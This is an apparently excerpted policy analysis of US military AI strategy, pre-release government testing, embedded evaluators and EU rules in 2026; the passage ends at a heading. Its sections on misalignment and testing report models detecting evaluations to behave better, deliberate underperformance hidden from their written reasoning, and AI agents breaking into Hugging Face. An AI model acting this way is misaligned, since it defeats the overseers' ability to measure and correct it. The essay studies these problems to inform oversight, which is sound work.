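3. Traceable. Staff understand the technology well enough to use it, and can audit its data, design and documentation.
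4. Reliable. Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses for as long as it is in service.
5. Governable. People can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

The fourth principle is hard to apply to a frontier model, because a general-purpose assistant has no short list of defined uses to test.

In June 2022 the department published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the work of applying the principles into 64 tasks and assigned them to specific offices. The strategy aimed in part to earn the trust of troops, who were unlikely to rely on AI in combat unless testing gave them a reason to.

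Weapons had older and stricter rules under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. If the system later changes, including through machine learning, testers must examine it again. A summary from DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, adds that some autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding.

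Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive also doesn't cover software that only advises, such as programs that recommend targets or rank courses of action, on the assumption that a person still decides.

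### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its new approach in a six-page strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. In his judgement, the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He did not define alignment or estimate either risk.

In NIST's terms, this is a decision to accept a risk. NIST expects an organisation to make that decision about a particular system, after mapping and measuring what could go wrong, but Hegseth made it for every system in advance. His ranking is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts travel reports, since its mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. It is much harder to defend for software that helps to choose targets, which he did not exempt.

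Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI, to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready for use within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models. If four suppliers each released a main model every 58 days, Anthropic's average in 2026, a new model would arrive about every two weeks, and testers who took the full 30 days would always have about two to work on. The 20 business days that the European code of practice considers appropriate for testing most serious risks would take 28 of the 30 calendar days. Developers, and sometimes civilian government testers, will already have examined the model, but probably not on the department's networks or missions.

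A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification, along with contracting, hiring, data sharing and security approvals. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the board and oversees the CDAO, which reported directly to the deputy secretary until 2025. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argues that the new reporting line helps his office work faster. It also makes the same official responsible for AI policy and for removing obstacles to AI.

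The CDAO has to measure how quickly seven lead projects deploy AI and report the results every month. One project develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The CDAO also ranks other AI projects by speed and impact. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This objection is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how projects affect missions, and an unreliable tool should do badly on those. But he didn't ask for a count of errors or near misses, so a manager who delays a project to fix a fault looks worse that month and gets no credit for preventing an accident.

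Hegseth kept the phrase "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. He wanted models free of ideological "tuning" and of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services were to include the words "any lawful use" within 180 days, by 8 July. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, warns that this requirement could conflict with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI.

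### Which rules survived

Hegseth did not cancel the 2020 principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. President Trump went further on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security.

| Rule | What it requires | Status after June 2026 |
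|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 25 (2024) and its guidance | Risk management for AI in national security | Cancelled |
| Principles (2020) and pathway (2022) | The five principles and the work of applying them | Not cancelled, but subject to alignment with the strategy and open to waiver |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Human judgement, realistic testing and senior review for autonomous weapons | In force until the update Trump ordered, and open to waiver |
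| Trump's memorandum (2026) | Testing, and AI that people can monitor and correct | Binding on the department |
| Laws on weapons testing | Field tests in realistic combat conditions | Binding, and beyond the board's power |
| Defence act for 2026 | Standard assessments of AI models and a senior committee on advanced AI | Binding, and beyond the board's power |

The guidance issued with the Biden memorandum banned some uses of AI and required testing and risk assessment for the most consequential of the rest. Trump's replacement forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, but its public text bans no weapon. It is more cautious than Hegseth's strategy in requiring AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calling for rigorous testing.

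Under the strategy's wording, the board could waive the directive's testing requirements, because they are department policy. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive senior review, and only for urgent military need, so the two documents may conflict. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers.

Only Congress can remove the testing duties set by statute. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites the law that requires field tests of weapons "under realistic combat conditions". *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the newer duties in the defence act.

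Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, says policy on autonomous weapons could change significantly. An update could also broaden the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identified.

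### The case for speed

Supporters' first argument for the new approach is competition with rivals. Hegseth calls military AI a race, and in his memorandum Trump accuses competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Supporters argue that American caution could get Americans killed if China fields better systems first. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, accepts a version of this argument, writing that when a nation is fighting for its survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early.

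They also point to the department's history of delay. Michael believes it has under-deployed AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). A CDAO official told a conference in 2026 that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go", as AFCEA, a defence association, reported. As examples of delay, Steckler cites the Army's twelve years to replace a fitness test and the Replicator programme, which launched in 2023, promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds.

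Slowness can also keep a bad system in service. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow, which took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Units began deploying without their Shadows, but the Army continued the programme until 2025, partly because junior leaders had no good way to report that it wasn't working. Hegseth wants feedback "within days not years", and feedback that fast might have ended the programme much sooner.

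Ukraine offers the best evidence for learning by use. It cut the time to test and approve drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works because the drones are cheap and people fly them, so a failure usually means losing one drone, and the pilot sees it at once. Steckler does not think the same method suits autonomous weapons. Ukraine itself trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even though more autonomous technology was becoming available.

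Some defenders think critics exaggerate the dangers of military AI. *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, criticizes some warnings for relying on tests that don't resemble responsible real-world use. This is a fair criticism of tests that give a chatbot a bizarre scenario and no supervision, but it is also a reason for the department to run more realistic tests.

Cutting safety rules may not save much time, however. Paul Scharre (2026), an executive at CNAS who also wants faster adoption, blames the delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a culture that resists change, and calls it a fallacy to blame policies or "hand-wringing about ethics." Two officials who worked on Replicator likewise told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for its disappointing results.

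Testing sometimes takes years. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after the contract but needed six more years of development and assessment before the Navy could use it. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, so it is hard to argue that the testing had been excessive.

### Misaligned systems and weaker thresholds

*Off Target* is the most direct answer to Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment. In it, Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu accept that the department has good reason to hurry, but they think misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability in ways that matter to a military moving quickly.

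A better model usually fixes unreliability, as when a targeting system often misses tanks because it can't recognise them. But if the system has learned to look for the wrong thing, a more capable version will find more of it. Withers and his colleagues illustrate this with a program trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a game. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. It had passed every test in training because the coin had always been there.

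Errors from misalignment can also add up. An unreliable logistics program occasionally wastes some fuel, but a misaligned one may keep making the same kind of bad decision until a whole unit is short of supplies.

Another difficulty is that models can recognise tests, as Astra often did. The CNAS paper reports that in some of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more.

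Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in the wrong number. A 30-day limit makes the underestimate worse if it leaves time only for standard tests, which are the easiest to recognise.

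Misalignment may be more likely to appear in war. Enemies try to create situations that models weren't trained for, and military work often requires secrecy and deception, while developers usually train models to be honest and helpful. Withers and his colleagues acknowledged that the worst behaviour until then had come from contrived experiments. Four months after they published in March, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The break-in was real, and it involved the kind of cyber ability that armed forces want.

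They recommend that the department run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators. A team of experts would get the same access as the model, such as the ability to read and send email, and look for ways to do harm without being detected. They also recommend that the department buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. Much of this could fit a fast schedule, because a good containment system can stay in place when a new model arrives. But the team would have to repeat the exercise when a model became much more capable.

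Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the debate has changed the meaning of safety. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety engineering with vague alternatives and used talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. They want military AI to meet risk thresholds that society broadly accepts, as older defence and nuclear systems had to.

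Khlaaf and West would reject Hegseth's blanket ranking, as would the CNAS researchers, but the two groups propose different remedies. Withers and his CNAS colleagues want the department to build expertise in alignment, while Khlaaf and West distrust safety methods that come from the AI industry and demand firm thresholds. Such thresholds would give "imperfect" a definite meaning, but they would be very hard for a frontier model to meet. Confirming a limit of one failure in a million uses, for example, would take about three million tests without a failure. A computer can run that many short questions in a month, but nobody can stage that many realistic battles. A strict threshold might therefore keep frontier models out of the most dangerous jobs, which Khlaaf and West would probably consider the right result.

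People who mainly want speed also have reason to support testing. Steckler thinks trust will decide how widely the armed forces use AI. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Haste can also produce equipment that has to be fixed or abandoned later. The Army rushed the M-16 rifle into service in Vietnam, and it often jammed. The Switchblade drones that Replicator bought had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine, which Steckler attributes to limited early testing. He wants the department to modernise its testing and pay for better test environments. But trust can be misplaced, since soldiers may come to rely on a tool simply because it has worked so far.

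### Adoption and testing during 2026

The department adopted AI fastest in software that helps people choose targets. Maven, a system made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. According to an official Steckler cites, image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

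Going from 100 to 5,000 targets a day would leave the same staff much less time to judge each one. If 100 officers, an invented number, each spent eight hours a day reviewing targets, they would have eight hours of working time for each of 100 targets but less than ten minutes for each of 5,000. If 1 per cent of the proposals were wrong, the number of wrong ones would rise from one a day to 50. Keeping it at one a day would require an error rate of 0.02 per cent. AI may well make fewer mistakes than tired analysts, but Directive 3000.09's testing duties don't apply to software that only recommends targets.

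Steckler concludes that the extra speed has not brought strategic success in Iran. He also notes that the military is formally investigating an air strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. He doesn't attribute the strike to AI, but when software speeds up targeting this much, investigators need to establish what part, if any, it played.

In May 2025, before the strategy appeared, the department decided to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and budget by 80 per cent. Two former directors of testing warned that the cuts could leave troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

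In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the department was following its own AI rules. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the auditors found the AI oversight office 70 per cent understaffed and nearly half of the responsible AI implementation plan unfinished. The main coordinating council had not met for months. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) adds that officials say AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the guidelines.

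The department had already had three and a half years to carry out the 2022 pathway when Hegseth signed his strategy, so some of the neglect probably began under leaders who praised the principles. But by ranking speed first, the strategy gave managers less reason to catch up.

The department's chief information officer approved procedures for AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), but adoption continued to outpace oversight. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the officials preparing the command issued a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous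 Warfare Command*).

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic asked for assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded, and Steckler reports that both faced criticism and resignations over the contracts.

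The two sides disagreed partly about how reliable the models were, as the CNAS researchers observe, but mostly about who should decide. The department's position is strong because voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and commanders answer for their orders, while nobody elected Anthropic. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has some control over the armed forces. But Anthropic knows its model's faults better than any customer does. The law also leaves a lot open, since Directive 3000.09 bans no weapon and does not precisely define "appropriate" human judgement.

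Trump's June memorandum sided firmly with the department. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* assesses the rule, which many people saw as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

Two federal courts have ruled differently on the government's designations of Anthropic. In August, a court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next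 Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described it in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The government has good reason to worry about a supplier's influence, since a company that can alter a model remotely could disable it during a battle. Trump's memorandum therefore requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. But developers use the same access to fix their mistakes. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update without asking its customers. A supplier that found a dangerous fault in a model on a military network would have to persuade the department to act, and the department would have to rely on an oversight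 office that auditors found 70 per cent understaffed to judge the warning.

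## US government testing before release

In January 2026 the Defense Department set a goal of using new models within 30 days of their public release. In June President Trump told officials to arrange up to 30 days of government access to the most capable models before release, to test how well the models could attack computer networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, leads this work. Companies take part voluntarily, at least on paper.

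### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May gave the government 90 days with each model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order gives it 30 days.

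The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

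Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners. King & Spalding, a law firm, describes them as 30 days before public release, which can be much later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners nine weeks before it released a similar model to the public, so government testing would have come nine weeks earlier under the order's wording than under the law firm's. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

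The government was already testing models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST reports that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. These arrangements are also voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to agree to them. Trump's order gave NIST only a consulting role. The NSA has more experience than NIST in attacking and defending networks, but it does most of its work in secret.

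The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be very good at designing biological weapons, or at deceiving its developer, without becoming a covered model. The order also does not specify what happens if a model turns out to be dangerous. It gives officials no power to block a release and states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

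### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The administration intervened in two releases before its framework was ready. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its model Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

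An Amazon report about a jailbreak (a way to get a model past its safeguards) apparently prompted the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials followed no formal testing process and had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing them, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It is unclear what the government tested in those 19 days, or what Anthropic changed to get its models back.

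If the jailbreak was the reason, the fault lay in Fable 5's safeguards, and a benchmark of raw ability might have missed it. Testers can use a copy without safeguards to learn whether a model is able to break into a bank, but they also need the version the public will use to learn whether a criminal could get it to do so.

The second case began on 26 June, when OpenAI confirmed leaks about its GPT-5.6 series. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI would at first give the models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the forecasting company Stratfor. OpenAI launched the models publicly on 9 July.

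| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed export controls after release | Pressed OpenAI to limit the first release |
| Dates | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |
| Length | 19 days | 13 days |
| Reason | Apparently Amazon's jailbreak report | Not public |
| Government tests | No formal process before the withdrawal; later tests not public | Not public |
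| Changes to the model or safeguards | Unclear | Unclear |

The GPT-5.6 preview was much closer to what Trump had ordered. Selected organisations got the models first, and nobody had to give up a tool they had started to use. With Fable 5, the government showed that it could reverse a release within days. But under NIST's framework, an organisation should measure a risk before responding to it, and officials apparently skipped that step. Transformer adds that the government's bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the motive. A published test result would have helped to clarify the motive.

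9 July was also the day OpenAI's agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began attacking Hugging Face. A government review of the public version could hardly have prevented this, because OpenAI had weakened that model's refusals for the test, and most of the activity came from a research model not meant for release. Under the June order, a developer may ask the government about a model still in development, but the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they never begin for a model the developer doesn't plan to release.

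### How much testers can learn in 30 days

A month is probably enough to determine how good a model is at attacking computers, which is the main question under the order. Testers can prepare the tasks in advance and run many of them at once. Astra broke into a web browser in 41 hours, and METR's tests of GPT-5 took three weeks. Thirty days is also longer than the few days some of OpenAI's testers got in 2025.

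Fixing what the testers find is harder to fit into the 30-day window. If the tests take three weeks, the developer has nine days to improve its safeguards and let the testers try again. If the tests take 20 business days, as in the European code, it has only two days. After several days of testing, OpenAI needed 27 days to get from its first warning about Astra to the public release, so even a developer working on its own model would have used up the whole window. Dangers that nobody is looking for may take even longer to find, as some of GPT-4's did.

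Extra time doesn't help much if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers run 1,000 realistic tasks a day for 30 days and never see the model misbehave. By the 3/*n* rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such tasks. The 90 days in the May draft would have lowered this limit to 1 in 30,000. But if the model detects 99 tests in 100, and always behaves well when it does, only 300 of the 30,000 tests are informative. The limit is then 1 in 100, and tripling the time lowers it only to 1 in 300.

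These numbers are more pessimistic than the evidence so far. Astra recognised that it was being tested in about half of Apollo's samples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so over 80 per cent of the time in some tests. The true rates could be higher, because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters less when the test measures ability, because a model that suspects it is being tested may still do its best. The danger is that it might do badly on purpose to avoid a high rating. Astra did this only when OpenAI told it to, but its written reasoning then revealed few of the deliberate mistakes. Classifying the benchmark helps a little, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, but it doesn't make an artificial task look like real work.

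A 30-day review fits a fast schedule partly because it does little to slow development. It delays each release by up to a month, but the company can train its next model in the meantime, so it can release just as many models a year. The order doesn't restrict internal use either, so staff can use the model under review to build its successor. The review mostly delays public access, which is reasonable if the main worry is criminals attacking networks, but much less so if the worry is what a model might do inside the company.

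### Whether this is licensing

Lawfare says the two interventions created a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, likewise describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Their case is strong because, after June, any company thinking of declining a review knew that the Commerce Department could force a model off the market and that OpenAI had chosen to cooperate.

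The White House has denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying in a statement quoted by King & Spalding that such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each initially called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reports, ten days before Anthropic had to withdraw its models.

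Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a formal licensing system without either invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new law from Congress. It also argues that courts would quickly stop an attempt. This is a good argument about the order, but it offered developers little protection that summer. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which Transformer says was never designed for this purpose, and OpenAI limited its own release, so there was no order for a court to overturn. Amodei's proposed law would give the government an explicit power to block models, with thresholds attached.

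Other critics mainly object to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published that week, policy consultant De Mooy (2026) objects partly because a group led by the NSA designed it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that the public will not learn which companies are covered, what criteria evaluators use or who the trusted partners are, so outside researchers can't check any result. In November the administration was still refusing to release information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

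Some of this secrecy makes sense because detailed results could show attackers what to try, and published questions would soon end up in training data. But a government can keep its questions secret and still publish the rules for deciding which models are covered, or a short statement that it has tested a particular model. Secrecy also makes planning harder for developers. A company that doesn't know where the threshold is can't leave a safety margin below it, and an engineer without a security clearance may never learn why a model exceeded it.

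The framework may also be too weak. It leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is right that a voluntary American programme can't do much about a Chinese developer. But it is odd to leave out American open models, because testing before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards.

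Stratfor warns that limits on the release and export of American models could slow innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. A predictable month-long wait would probably hurt sales less than a sudden withdrawal, since customers can plan around the wait.

The complaints about strength and weakness can both be true. A licensing authority usually publishes what an applicant must prove, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. Of these, the June order contains only a time limit. It therefore puts much of the pressure of a licensing system on developers but gives the public little of the assurance that a licence is supposed to provide.

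### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies backed a different kind of scrutiny, in which outsiders called embedded evaluators work inside a company while it trains, tests and uses its models, ideally with the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.

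On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
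2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer begins during training, months before the June order's 30-day period. But the Accord creates no legal duties. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, while the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. There is some reason to doubt that companies will follow the Accord consistently, because those that signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 followed them very unevenly.

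In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, a Brookings Institution article, Wheeler (2026) mainly objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. OpenAI soon provided an example when, on 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord. On 12 September, Sam Altman had promised evaluators the same access as an employee. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and finds OpenAI's reading of the Accord plausible, but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

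Even so, they allow much more than a 30-day review. Apollo Research is sending six people to work at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including whether training rewards such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning. Four months is long enough for two or three releases at the pace OpenAI kept the previous winter. Watching models do real work should also reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

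Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's, and that the company was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as its own staff do, because it can't publish everything relevant to safety.

Evaluators that close to a company may find it hard to stay independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asks that evaluators control what they write, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks each company to embed several organisations and let them disagree in public. A nonprofit such as METR can meet the condition about other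 business more easily than Accenture, an Anthropic evaluator that is also a consultancy helping large companies adopt AI.

Embedded evaluators also have to keep secrets, as Anthropic's redactions to the November assessment of its research showed. However, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Apollo has secured a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers still can't check the reasoning, but they know more about how much they are taking on trust than they do with the NSA's tests.

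Access alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An embedded team might have noticed the warning signs in May, but some of OpenAI's own staff did notice them, and the tests still went ahead. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. If Anthropic had claimed that its weapons classifiers covered everyone who used its models, an evaluator could have disproved this at any time in the eleven months when the classifiers were not running on contractors' chats. Someone at Anthropic would still have had to turn them on, and under the Accord the board's committee must make sure that happens.

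## The EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law

Unlike the companies' September Accord, which President Trump called morally binding, the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are legally binding. Both require frontier developers to keep assessing risk for as long as they build and offer models, but neither makes them wait for permission to release one. Developers judge the risk and report their reasoning, and officials can penalise them afterwards.

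### What the EU asks of frontier developers

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes with the most advanced abilities and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act's *Article 55* (2024) requires the developer to test such a model, including by attacking it, and to reduce systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

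The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its Safety and Security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and developers may demonstrate compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories recognise both that risk assessment is "iterative and continuous" and that the precautionary principle has an important role where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

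A signatory first writes a framework that defines tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current capabilities. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, so it must attempt some of the foresight that frontier development usually lacks.

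The developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or a new group of users, and a full assessment before release. It repeats the full assessment whenever something seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. New abilities or tools can do this, as can a serious incident, a near miss or the discovery that an earlier test was inaccurate. Every full assessment covers at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The developer may reuse earlier results that still apply.

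After the assessment, signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. This rule applies risk avoidance to development as well as release. Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve after testing, the tests miss some of its abilities, or someone gets around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues had found that companies' thresholds often lack such margins. The Code requires one but specifies only that its size should be "appropriate".

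The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report includes the reasons for accepting the risk, the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

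A company that the AI Office considers is acting in good faith can release a model with a shorter interim report and send the full report up to 15 business days later. Those three weeks are more than a third of the 58-day average gap between Anthropic's main releases in 2026. Fable 5 superseded Opus 4.8 after 12 days, so a full report on Opus 4.8 could have arrived after its successor was on sale.

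Developers don't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, publish a summary or send regular updates for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must pose no materially different danger, score no higher on quick benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and have no known feature likely to increase the risk.

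This saves effort on small or cheap models, but seldom on frontier models, because companies build those to score higher. It also lets small increases in risk add up, because each newly assessed model can serve as the reference for the next. The same can happen whenever developers judge marginal risk. A developer can prevent this buildup by always comparing new versions with the same original model.

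### Three updates in six months

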